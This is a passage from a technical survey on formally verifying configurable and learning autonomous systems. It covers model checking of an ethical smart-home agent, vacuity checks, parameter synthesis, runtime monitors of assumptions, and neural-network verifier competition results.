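AJPF varied whether each guard was true, including the guards on the inference rules. The case study has six contexts: daytime, being awake at night, fire, a parent watching television, a parent wrapping presents, and noise. Six true-or-false guards give at most 64 combinations per step, and AJPF checked every sequence of these combinations. The proof covers a fire that starts while a parent is wrapping presents, and one that starts just after the children go quiet.

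The contexts kept their original contents in every run. No run tried a different utility for safety or included a context that wasn't on the list. In the terms of the earlier sections, the guards were free at every step, but the table of utilities was fixed. If the utilities were free as well, the proof would fail, because the checker could choose values that make safety worthless.

Suppose a resident adds a context for exam season in which quiet children have a utility of 60. The fire context doesn't mention quiet, so the consistency condition is satisfied. If a fire starts while the children are noisy, then ignoring small penalties, turning on the console scores 60 and evacuating scores 50, so the utilitarian agent turns on the console. Because the model allows the noise to continue forever, the checker would report a run in which nobody ever evacuates. In a real house, the console might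 quiet the children and the evacuation would then start a few minutes late, which the requirement permits because it has no deadline.

Anyone who writes or edits a context therefore needs a new proof, as Dennis and colleagues intend. If a change breaks a requirement, the counterexample shows the resident a specific situation in which the house would violate it. They also note that legal and social constraints may apply whatever the resident prefers, so someone else may need to set the requirement.

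### The house that would not evacuate

One might think a proof is unnecessary if the affected people read the rules and approve them. Dennis and Fisher argue against this with the failure mentioned earlier, which they met while developing JUNO. It arose under a third ethical theory, the *principle of double effect*, which comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad consequences. JUNO's version has five conditions:

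- The action itself must not have negative utility.
- None of its intended consequences may have negative utility.
- At least one intended consequence must have positive utility.
- No negative consequence may be a means to a positive one.
- The total utility must be positive.

In the example, there is a fire and it is dark. The utility of having the lights on is −1, because they use electricity, and the utility of people being safe is +10. People can leave only if they can see, and they can see only if the lights are on. The house has four options:

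| Option | Do people get out? | Total utility | Why it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | 0 | The total is not positive |
| Turn on the lights | No | −1 | The total is not positive |
| Attempt an evacuation in the dark | No | 0 | The total is not positive |
| Turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation | Yes | +9 | The lights, at −1, are a means to safety |

The last option has by far the best total, but the fourth condition forbids it regardless of the sizes of the numbers. The condition would still rule it out if the lights carried a penalty of 0.001 and safety had a value of a million. This obstacle disappears in daylight, when people can see without the lights, so a daytime fire drill would not have revealed it.

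The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher published also breaks the second condition, because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence. They attribute the failure to the fourth condition, whose effect they did not fully understand when they wrote the model. The JUNO team could not agree on a solution, which is partly why the example did not appear until 2024. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the rescue rather than a means to it.

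A resident could reasonably approve every line of that model. Lights cost a little, safety is worth more, and people need to see their way out. The failure comes from combining these statements with the ethical theory, and the result is hard to work out in one's head. Dennis and Fisher consider whether working more carefully with stakeholders (the people whose values the system should respect) would solve the problem, but say this isn't always possible.

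They distinguish between checking that the program follows its ethical theory correctly and checking that the rules give acceptable results in particular scenarios, such as a fire at night. The governor proof is of the first kind. The house that would not evacuate was following its theory correctly, so only the second kind of check could find the fault.

It may therefore be more useful for stakeholders to approve the requirements than the utilities, because a requirement such as "If there is a fire, the house always tries to evacuate" is easier to judge than a table of numbers. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which also recommends BDI agents and AJPF, suggests translating the formal properties into natural language so that people without training in logic can check them. Someone still has to think of the right requirements.

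### When the rules come from data

Dennis and Fisher expect their methods to carry over to learned rules if training produces something explicit, such as a list of rules in logical form. A model checker can then treat a learned rule just like one written by a person. Their 2018 survey describes a system called GenEth that produces such rules. It learns from the judgements of professional ethicists how to choose between two actions, and its output is a set of inequalities. For example, the first action might be chosen when it is worse for privacy by more than 2 points but the second is worse for patient safety by more than 1.

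Researchers can sometimes rewrite a numerical component as explicit logic. One robot scored its options with a weighted sum that included how close each option would bring a human to danger. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports checking a system of this kind with AJPF, and Dennis and Fisher explain that this involved converting the scores into logical comparisons of who would be harmed and how badly. Such a proof applies to the converted version, so the robot has to run that version for the proof to cover its behaviour.

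Dennis and Fisher think that formal verification may not currently be possible for systems that learn their ethical behaviour entirely from data, and they suggest testing instead. Learned utilities are an intermediate case, because JUNO's check can run on the table of numbers that training produces, but it must run again after each update. Dennis and Fisher propose this kind of on-the-spot re-verification for systems that adapt to their users. If the check took as long as the larger satellite checks, there would be time to run it when a house updated its utilities overnight, but a house that updated them after every remark from a resident would have to keep using the old table until the check finished.

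A newer approach, presented in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025), checks the rules themselves. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that a statement such as "the risk is high" can be partly true. The method translates them into a Petri net, a graph that shows which conclusions can trigger which further rules, and searches it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. The design allows the system to learn rules from data, but in the current version experts write them by hand. The search for contradictions is more general than JUNO's consistency condition because it can find conflicts that appear only after several rules fire in sequence. But none of these four faults describes the house that would not evacuate, whose causal rules were complete and consistent.

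## How can the permitted configurations be narrowed without fixing one?

If the toy house's slider may take any value, the house with θ = 5 fails. If the proof fixes the slider at 1, it covers only that setting. A *constrained choice*, like the one for the train's acceleration, lies between these extremes by putting a test after the free choice:

c := * ; ?(c ≤ 3)

The condition is an assumption, in this case that residents can use only the phone app, which offers no value above 3. Under this assumption, the house with θ = 5 is safe. An assumption can also link several inputs or successive values of one input. For example, JUNO's consistency condition restricts which contexts can appear together on the list.

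The inclusion Runs(real system) ⊆ Runs(model) now holds only if every real setting satisfies the assumption, and the verifier doesn't check this. If the assumption is too loose, such as c ≤ 6, spurious counterexamples return at 5 and 6, and an engineer has to spend time investigating them. An assumption that is too tight is worse, because the proof still succeeds when real settings fall outside it. For example, if the landlord's web page lets him set the slider to 10, the house may not evacuate despite the proof.

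### A verified car that crashed

An experiment on the cruise-control agent by Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, shows both the benefit and the danger of narrowing the inputs. The requirement was that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. With free inputs, AJPF explored 4,906 states in about half an hour. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10 of the 16 input combinations. With these assumptions, AJPF explored 1,677 states in a little over eight minutes.

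For this agent, the assumptions only saved time, since the requirement holds without them. The agent refused to accelerate in unsafe conditions and braked even if the driver was trying to accelerate. The researchers then altered it so that it would no longer override the driver. The altered agent fails the requirement when inputs are unrestricted, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. The assumptions rule out such a driver, so the proof succeeds under them. In a motorway simulator, the researchers could make the verified car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe.

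This is a good reason to check the agent with free inputs first and add hypotheses afterwards to derive further properties, as Dennis and colleagues recommend. Any property that passes the first check doesn't depend on the hypotheses.

An assumption can easily exclude ordinary events. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports a later version of the experiment, which replaced the assumption about both pedals with the assumption that the car never believes it is at the speed limit until the driver has accelerated. Together with the remaining assumption, this cut the search from 7,378 states to 2,947. But the agent's job is to accelerate to the limit by itself while the driver touches neither pedal, so a normal journey could apparently break the new assumption.

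### Vacuous proofs

Suppose one engineer assumes c ≤ 3 because of the app, and another assumes c ≥ 5 because of a rule in the tenancy agreement. No value satisfies both assumptions, so the model has no runs. The empty set is a subset of every set of executions, so the verifier gives a *vacuous* proof that the house always evacuates, and would also prove that it never does. As a simple safeguard, engineers can use the verifier to try to prove something plainly false, such as 0 = 1. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

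More often, some runs remain but none reaches the situation the requirement covers. *LASA* (2025), which concerns security checks for computer chips, gives the standard example: "always, if p holds, then eventually q holds" is true of any model in which p never holds. The smart home's evacuation requirement has this form, so if an assumption about the sensors happens to exclude fires, the requirement holds no matter what the house does.

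In 2001, Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect this, and according to *Bounded Loops* (2026) it has become a standard step in commercial model checkers. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes the method as replacing part of the requirement and checking again. If no replacement can change the result, that part had no effect on the proof. When the part occurs only once, the tool needs to try only one replacement, either "true" or "false", whichever makes the requirement harder to satisfy.

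For the smart home, the tool replaces "the house eventually attempts to evacuate" with "false". The requirement becomes "always, if there is a fire, then false", which means that there is never a fire. If this also passes, the original proof was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run with a fire, and the house attempts to evacuate in that run because the original proof covers every run. An engineer can read the trace to check that the proof covers at least one emergency.

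Each part of the requirement needs one such extra check, and the problem is harder when a part occurs several times. A vacuity check also can't detect an assumption that is merely too tight. With c ≤ 3, the model still contains many fires, and nothing in it refers to the landlord's web page.

### Computing the safe settings

A tool can use *parameter synthesis* to work out which settings are safe, rather than testing a guessed assumption. For the toy house with θ = 5, it would return c < 5.

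Suppose the house reports fires to a monitoring centre over a radio link that loses each message with probability p, independently of earlier losses. The house sends the report once, and sends it again if the first copy is lost. The report must arrive with probability at least 0.99. Let s₁ be the probability of success with one attempt left, and s₂ the probability with two left:

s₁ = 1 − p

s₂ = (1 − p) + p·s₁ = 1 − p²

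The requirement 1 − p² ≥ 0.99 means p² ≤ 0.01, so the loss rate p can be at most 0.1. Ordinary verification over the range 0 to 0.2 would return "no", perhaps with one value of p that violates the requirement, whereas synthesis returns the boundary, p = 0.1. If residents can also configure the number of attempts n, the condition becomes pⁿ ≤ 0.01. The loss rate can then be at most 1% with one attempt and about 21.5% with three.

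This model is a *parametric Markov chain*, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, some of which are formulas over parameters whose values are still free to choose. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys the methods for analysing such chains. The most direct method eliminates states one at a time, as we did above, until a single formula gives the probability of success. This formula can become very large. For example, if a report must pass through n links with loss rates x₁ to xₙ, the probability of success is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), which multiplies out to 2ⁿ terms.

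### Refinement by counterexample

*Parameter lifting* avoids the formula by checking a whole range of values at once. Suppose a porch light turns on each evening with probability y, which the residents set to make the house look occupied. They want the chance that it is on tonight and off tomorrow to be at most 0.3. That chance is y(1 − y), which never exceeds 0.25, so every setting is safe.

Parameter lifting gives each state of the model its own copy of y and tries only the ends of the range. For the range 0 to 1, setting y = 1 tonight and y = 0 tomorrow gives a probability of 1. No constant setting does this, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool splits the range in half and tries again. The worst case in each half is 0.5, which is still too high. If the tool keeps halving the ranges that fail, it proves every setting safe after 15 checks, the narrowest of which cover ranges one-sixteenth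 wide.

This is a form of *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which is a loop:

1. Build an over-approximation of the system.
2. Check the requirement. If it holds, it also holds for the system, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, test whether the system itself can produce the counterexample. If it can, report a real violation.
4. If it can't, make the model more precise so as to exclude that counterexample, and return to step 2.

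The loop may run forever on some systems, so tools for Markov chains usually stop once they have classified a chosen share of the parameter space, such as 95%, as safe or unsafe. The unclassified part lies mostly along the boundary between safe and unsafe values. In the radio example, any range with p = 0.1 in its interior, however narrow, contains both.

Step 4 removes only runs that the detailed description rules out, so the proof still covers everything in that description. An engineer who adds an assumption by hand, such as c ≤ 3, also removes runs, but does so because of a belief about an app.

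The porch-light result holds only while y stays constant. If residents may change it between evenings, y = 1 followed by y = 0 is a real violation. However, lifting lets the copies differ, so any range that passes also covers settings that change within it.

### What the tools can handle

Jansen and colleagues report these results:

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the exact formula | Circuit with about 300,000 states | 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds |
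| Find the exact formula | Network of 76 random variables with 200 parameters | About 7.5 million terms in about 400 seconds |
| Map safe and unsafe values by lifting | Distributed algorithm with 33 states and 1 parameter | 64% of values in milliseconds, then only 2% more in an hour |
| Map safe and unsafe values with an arithmetic solver | The same algorithm | At least 99% of values in 15 seconds |
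| Map safe and unsafe values | Three networks with 8 parameters each | 80–90% of values in roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds |

The number of parameters is usually a tighter limit than the number of states. Lifting works well up to about 15 parameters, or more if separating the copies makes little difference. A smart home with 20 continuous sliders exceeds that limit, since halving each slider's range once gives over a million boxes. The survey also mentions models with millions of states and thousands of parameters, but there the task is to find one safe setting, which optimisation methods can do on larger models than those where all settings can be mapped. One safe setting might be enough for an installer who needs a default.

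Newer methods allow more kinds of model. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) permits whole-number parameters, such as the number of times to send a message. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) covers requirements with a deadline. Its method reached a definite answer for every benchmark region it checked, usually within a second.

Delays and deadlines without probabilities need a different model, the *parametric timed automaton*, which has clocks and conditions that compare them with unknown constants. Suppose a home controller reads a smoke detector every T seconds, then waits d seconds to rule out a false alarm, and must order an evacuation within 60 seconds of the first smoke. Synthesis should return the constraint T + d ≤ 60. *Formalizing Time4sys using parametric timed automata* (2019) explains that IMITATOR, a leading tool, searches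 for every combination of values that can reach a bad state. The remaining combinations are safe.

Undecidability is an obstacle as well as size: no algorithm can solve every case of the general problem, and a search may never finish. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) obtained exact answers for all its models because none of them contained a cycle. A controller that repeatedly reads its sensors does contain a cycle, so exact answers aren't guaranteed for it. The tools can also be wrong. *Random Generation of Small Quantitative Automata for Algorithm Debugging* (2026) tested timed-automata algorithms on small random models and found five previously unknown bugs in a mature tool.

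### Many on/off options at once

Many configurations are lists of n switches, and the 2ⁿ combinations soon become too many to check separately. *Model Checking Lots of Systems* (Classen, Heymans and colleagues, 2010) extends transition systems with *features*, options that a system may or may not have. In a *featured transition system*, each step has a condition specifying which features make it possible. The checker searches the combined model once and records which configurations can reach each state.

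Suppose option A locks the doors at night, option B unlocks them when the alarm sounds, and option C plays music in the evening. The search starts with all eight configurations. Only the four with A on can reach a state with locked doors. When the alarm sounds, the two that also have B on unlock the doors, while the other two leave people trapped. The checker reports that the requirement fails exactly when A is on and B is off.

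Adding 17 more options that don't affect the doors would leave that answer unchanged, though it would now cover 262,144 failing configurations out of 1,048,576. The search would still distinguish only three groups: configurations without A, those with both A and B, and those with A but not B. The amount of work avoided therefore depends on how many configurations behave alike. If every combination behaved differently, the checker might have to follow each one separately.

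Frozen variables, described earlier, also cover every configuration in one check. But an ordinary model checker typically stops at the first violation, which might have A on, B off and C on, and the engineer then has to work out that C is irrelevant. With a complete description of the failing configurations, such as "A without B", the engineer can program the settings menu to prevent users from turning on A unless B is on.

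The basic method keeps the options fixed throughout a run. *Model checking adaptive software with featured transition systems* applies the method to adaptive software. In *Featured Games*, Fahrenberg and Legay (2020) extend it to two-player games, which are closer to the contest between controller and environment in module checking.

### Checking assumptions during operation

A system can enforce an assumption about its settings by rejecting values that violate it, provided that every way of changing the settings applies the same check. Rejecting input can't enforce assumptions about the environment, such as how many messages a radio link loses or when a driver accelerates. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that developers can't confirm assumptions about an environment until they know which environment it is, and propose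 checking them after deployment with a runtime monitor.

Ferrando and colleagues write their assumptions once, as a *trace expression*, which describes the permitted sequences of events. Software translates it into both the environment model for AJPF and the monitor, so an engineer can't update only one of them. They had not yet proved that the translation into the model is faithful. While the car runs, the monitor tracks which events may come next and reports an error if a different one arrives. In the simulated crash, it reported an error at the moment the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions. In the 2021 experiments, the monitor took about half a millisecond per event, regardless of the length of the run.

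The monitor reads the agent's beliefs and actions, so it raises no alarm when a faulty sensor reports that an unsafe road is safe. Software between the sensor and the controller can also change the data's format, so Sokolsky and colleagues add a separate proof that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumption.

Some assumptions are impossible to check this way. No finite observation can violate "Residents eventually stop changing the exit signs", because it is a liveness property, whereas a monitor can test "Residents change the signs at most once an hour". Assumptions about probabilities are also hard to check. Even if p is exactly 0.1, which is acceptable, the radio link will lose at least two of its first ten messages about 26% of the time, so a monitor needs a long record to estimate p reliably.

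If an alarm occurs during testing, developers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. After deployment, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, switching to a failsafe system, or reasoning about whether the current situation is safe. The last option is useful because a broken assumption isn't always dangerous. A driver who touches both pedals may come to no harm, and a car that shut down each time would be unusable. It helps to know which assumptions failed, and the monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) lists them. Monitors can also check assumptions about a learned component's outputs, as in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

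A failsafe needs a proof that doesn't rely on the broken assumption. The original cruise-control agent has such a proof, because AJPF verified it with free inputs. The altered car could therefore switch to the original agent when the alarm sounds, but that agent would then override the driver, which the alteration was meant to prevent. The proof would also have to cover an agent that takes over mid-journey, with the car already accelerating towards an obstacle.

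## What can be proved when the learned parameters are known?

After training, θ is a list of known numbers, so a verifier can try to prove the all-configurations claim for one particular neural network. Such a network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to the results, most often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer receives the sensor readings and, in a configurable controller, the settings. The verifier treats a setting c like a sensor reading, as an input that may take any value in its declared range.

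### Passing ranges through a network

Suppose a heater's controller has two ReLU units:

u = ReLU(x + c) − ReLU(x − c)

Here x measures how cold the room is, c is the residents' comfort setting, and u is the heating power in kilowatts. Both x and c lie between 0 and 1. The requirement is u ≥ 0, because a heater can't deliver negative power.

The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers:

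- x + c lies in [0, 2], and so does ReLU(x + c).
- x − c lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − c) lies in [0, 1].
- u therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The true range is [0, 2], so the requirement holds, but the verifier can't prove it because its lower bound is −1. That bound combines the smallest value of the first term, which needs x = 0, with the largest value of the second, which needs x = 1, and no room can have both values at once. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it bounds each term separately and ignores that both depend on x.

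### Relaxation and splitting

A better method keeps each quantity as a formula in x and c for as long as it can. Since x + c is never negative, ReLU(x + c) is simply x + c. The second unit is *undecided*, because x − c can have either sign. The verifier replaces it with a *relaxation*, a simpler shape that contains the unit's graph. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2 that joins its endpoints. This gives

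u ≥ (x + c) − (x − c + 1)/2 = (x + 3c − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2

The error is half what it was, but the bound is still negative. The next step is to split the problem on the sign of x − c:

- If x ≥ c, then ReLU(x − c) = x − c, so u = 2c ≥ 0.
- If x < c, then ReLU(x − c) = 0, so u = x + c ≥ 0.

The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds for every room and setting. Verifiers for larger networks repeat this process, known as *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds, split on an undecided unit if the bounds are too loose, and bound each case. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, although tight bounds often settle a case without further splitting.

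The split works here because the verifier still has the formulas. With interval arithmetic alone, the case x ≥ c would again give a lower bound of −1. Cutting the ranges of x and c into boxes of width w raises this bound to −w, so halving both ranges ten times proves u ≥ −0.001, but no amount of halving proves u ≥ 0.

An annual competition for network verifiers, VNN-COMP, allows a rough comparison of these strategies. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. Agate uses interval arithmetic and splits the input ranges. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, uses linear relaxations without splitting. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound. The table shows how many requirements each of them proved:

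| Task | Inputs | Agate | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| Malware classification (MalBeWare) | About 4,000 | 0 | 120 | 121 |

Agate is an early version, which may partly explain its result of zero. But splitting input ranges should work well with five inputs and badly with 4,000, and the results are consistent with that.

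### What more settings cost

Splitting ranges into boxes has the same drawback here as in parameter lifting, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of settings. If each range is split into eight pieces, adding three settings multiplies the number of boxes by 512.

Splitting on units avoids this direct dependence on the number of inputs. The amount of computation then depends on how many units the input ranges leave undecided. If c stays below 0.5 and x stays above 0.5, x − c is always positive and the heater controller needs no split. A wider range for c leaves the second unit undecided. Narrowing the permitted configurations can therefore reduce the computation for this kind of proof too.

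The size of a network does not alone determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the requirements let only a single pixel vary. A program called ReluSplitter can make a requirement harder to prove by rewriting the network to have more undecided units while still computing the same function.

If a verifier lets an on/off setting range over all of [0, 1], it may report a violation at 0.5, which nobody can select. The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this by giving each network a second output that is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. The rest of the network encodes a Boolean formula with up to 100 variables, and the verifier must find values that make the formula true or prove that there are none. Checking a network over on/off settings is therefore at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability,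 for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, but four tools solved all 100 of the benchmark's instances.

### From one step to the closed loop

A bound on u covers a single decision. *Reachability analysis* extends this to the closed loop: the verifier puts the range of u into the plant's equations to get a range for the next state, then passes that range through the network again. The set it calculates for each step contains every state that the loop can reach at that step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to the last step calculated.

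Errors accumulate because each step starts from the over-approximation that the previous step produced. Suppose a thermostat setting c and a room temperature y both use a scale from 0 to 1, standing for 15 to 25 °C. At each step the controller closes half the gap:

u = (c − y)/2, and the next temperature is y + u

The next temperature is the midpoint of y and c, so it never leaves the scale. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it does not track that u is low when y is high. It bounds u by [−0.5, 0.5], then adds the range of y to get [−0.5, 1.5]. The width of the range grows from 1 to 2 in the first step, to 3.5 in the second, and to about 114 after ten. In degrees, the computed range is then −550 °C to 590 °C, which extends well below absolute zero.

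Tools for closed loops use shapes that preserve correlations. A *zonotope*, for example, describes every quantity in terms of shared sources of uncertainty. Let y = 0.5 + 0.5a and c = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The next temperature is then 0.5 + 0.25a + 0.25b, which lies in [0, 1] as it should. The tool must still either relax or split each undecided ReLU unit. One split per step gives up to 1,024 cases after ten steps, while relaxing adds a new source of uncertainty each time. Tools eventually have to simplify the shapes, which loses some correlations.

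How the verifier uses the symbol b also determines whether "every c" means every constant setting or every sequence of settings. If the setting stays constant, the temperature after ten steps is within about 0.01 °C of it. A verifier can prove this only by using the same b at every step. If it gives c a fresh range at each step, it allows residents to keep changing the setting, and the claim is false in that case.

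An invariant avoids the accumulation. If y and c are both on the scale, the next y is on the scale too. Proving this for one step covers any number of steps, even when the setting changes. For complicated plants, developers sometimes train a second network to describe the invariant set. The competition benchmark cersyve joins such a network to the controller and a model of the plant, so that an ordinary network verifier can check all three as one network.

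That approach requires the plant to fit inside a network. In a benchmark on the stability of a drone, the plant is a small network that its designers trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. The proof covers this network, so a claim about the drone needs a separate bound on how much the two differ. Ordinary program code around a network causes a similar problem. One database index used several networks and a switch that chose between them, which verifiers handled poorly or not at all. The benchmark's designers therefore trained a single larger network to replace the networks and the switch, and proofs about the replacement don't cover the original program.

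### What verifiers solved in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks, and its main track contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

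These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Learned safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Drone stability | 275 | About 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
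| Image classification by vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. The tools differed more on the drone benchmark, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances and the next-best tool solved nine. All 36 results on traffic signs were counterexamples, so no tool proved any of those networks robust.

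The organisers also included 60 deliberately difficult instances from image classifiers whose training was meant to make verification easier. The best tool solved 38 of them.

The control problems in the table have between two and six state variables, so we can't infer much from these successes about controllers with cameras or dozens of settings. The problems also cover only a single step. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a separate annual competition category, within ARCH-COMP, for loops that run for many steps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability among the challenges of verifying learning systems.

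Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN had one such failure, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden hard-to-find violations. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, but that benchmark's designers had filtered out most instances with violations, so it would rarely expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

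### When the learned model supplies probabilities

A learned component may predict probabilities instead of choosing actions. Suppose a model uses the weather and a power setting to predict the probability p that the smart home's radio loses a message, and the house resends each message until it arrives. The expected number of attempts h satisfies

h = 1 + p·h

Both p and h are unknown until we specify the setting and the weather. The equation multiplies these two unknowns, which makes it *bilinear* and usually much harder to optimise over than a linear one.

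Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, study Markov chains whose probabilities and rewards come from decision trees, small neural networks or other learned models. They find the best or worst value of a quantity, such as the probability of failure or the total cost, over a whole set of inputs to those models. Their method has five steps:

1. Find the smallest and largest value of each model output over the permitted inputs.
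2. Convert these into ranges for the chain's probabilities and rewards.
3. Bound the total future reward from each state. If each period counts λ times as much as the one before, with λ below 1, the total is at most the largest reward divided by 1 − λ.
4. Tighten those bounds with an iterative method for equations whose coefficients are ranges.
5. Give the original equations and all the bounds to a general-purpose solver.

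The first four steps lose correlations, as interval arithmetic does for the heater. This doesn't affect the final answer, because the solver still has the exact equations and uses the bounds only to narrow its search.

For decision trees eight questions deep, the method took 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 665 seconds for the solver alone. Most of the gain came from step 3. In a separate test, removing step 4 made no difference, but removing step 3 as well raised the average from about 2 seconds to 282. Neural networks were harder. The solver alone ran out of time even with five neurons. The full method solved every case with one hidden layer but often ran out of time with two layers of 20 neurons.

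Maaz and Chan also applied the method to a 20-state model of patients after cardiac arrest, using data on 22,017 cases in Canada. A decision tree predicts a patient's condition on leaving hospital from age, sex, the time until defibrillation and other facts. They found that the highest possible net monetary benefit, a measure that sets health gains against costs, was about 50% higher for men than for women. This compares the best case in each group, so it does not directly show how the averages differ. The problem is also easier than the general one because the tree determines only where patients start in the model. The later probabilities and the rewards are fixed, so no products of unknowns remain.

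### Extracting a program from a network

Developers can try to recover the procedure a network has learned instead of bounding its outputs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) train small controllers that move across a grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time. The grid can grow without limit. The training examples show what an expert controller reads, writes and does next, but not its internal states.

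Some controllers trained on additions of at most three digits correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. One such test took over 50 million consecutive steps. These results don't prove that the controllers always add correctly. The researchers constructed a 14-state controller that matches the expert on every training-length addition but stops too early on longer ones.

A longer test cannot settle the matter in general either. Their undecidability lemma shows that no algorithm can, for every pair of such controllers, return a length L such that agreement on all inputs up to length L guarantees agreement on all inputs. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. The lemma depends on the unlimited grid. Two controllers with finite memory and no grid do have such a length, which depends on their numbers of states. Even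 with the grid, a proof about one particular pair may still be possible.

To obtain such proofs, the researchers first extract a finite table of states and transitions. One method records the network's internal values as it runs, groups nearby values into states, and merges states until each state and symbol lead to only one next state. The other continues training until every transition probability is close to 0 or 1, then picks the most likely transition. Eight proofs show that the extracted tables match the expert's behaviour on valid inputs of any length. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked the arguments, and separate programs checked the finite parts.

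Some of the tables are interpreters, which read a program from the grid and run it. The program is a configured input with no length limit, and the proof covers every correctly encoded program. The proof guarantees that the controller follows the program, even if the program does something harmful.

The proofs apply to the extracted tables. To extend them to the original networks, one must assume either that no further run would change the table, or that the network's internal values always stay close enough to the table's states. Tests support these assumptions, and in one case the table stopped changing after 23 recorded runs. But nobody has proved the assumptions, so a developer who wants the guarantee would do better to install the table instead of the network.

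### Why retraining voids the proof

The heater proof depends on the weights of that particular network. Suppose retraining changes the weight on the second unit from 1 to 1.1:

u = ReLU(x + c) − 1.1 × ReLU(x − c)

With x = 1 and c = 0, the power is now −0.1. The old proof is still correct for the old network, but the house no longer uses that network. A proof covering both networks would have to treat the weight as unknown, which is a much harder problem.

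Even without retraining, rounding can change a network's outputs slightly. Ladner and colleagues use fixed software versions to check counterexamples, because results very close to a limit can depend on how a computer does the arithmetic. A requirement that a network meets with no margin, like u ≥ 0 for the heater, is especially vulnerable to these small changes.

It may be practical to verify small controllers again after each training run. All 186 collision-avoidance checks have a combined time limit of six hours. However, the new network may fail verification, and knowing only that it failed gives the developer little idea of how to train a better one.

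*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using the verifier's bounds during training. Its controllers manage internet congestion by deciding how much data a computer may send before it receives an acknowledgement. One requirement is that this amount must not increase after data has waited too long in a queue. At each training step, the verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound the controller's possible outputs, then measures how far the bounds lie from the permitted range. The training reward includes this distance, so for the heater, a network with a lower bound of −0.1 would score better than one with −1, even though both fail the check.

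C3 started from Orca, an existing learned controller that could leave much of a connection unused when delay measurements were off by up to 5%. C3 reduced 95th-percentile delay by up to 78% compared with Orca, while using a similar share of the available bandwidth. These figures come from experiments, whereas the formal certificates concern the controller's next output and cover large parts of the input space, but not all of it. The verifier also has to recalculate its bounds whenever training changes the weights, so only certificates for the final weights apply to the deployed controller.

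## What can be proved when the learned parameters are unknown?

The obvious way to prove a property for every θ is to treat θ as an unconstrained variable, but this rarely succeeds. When it does, the proof usually doesn't depend on anything the controller learned.

### Why a free θ proves so little

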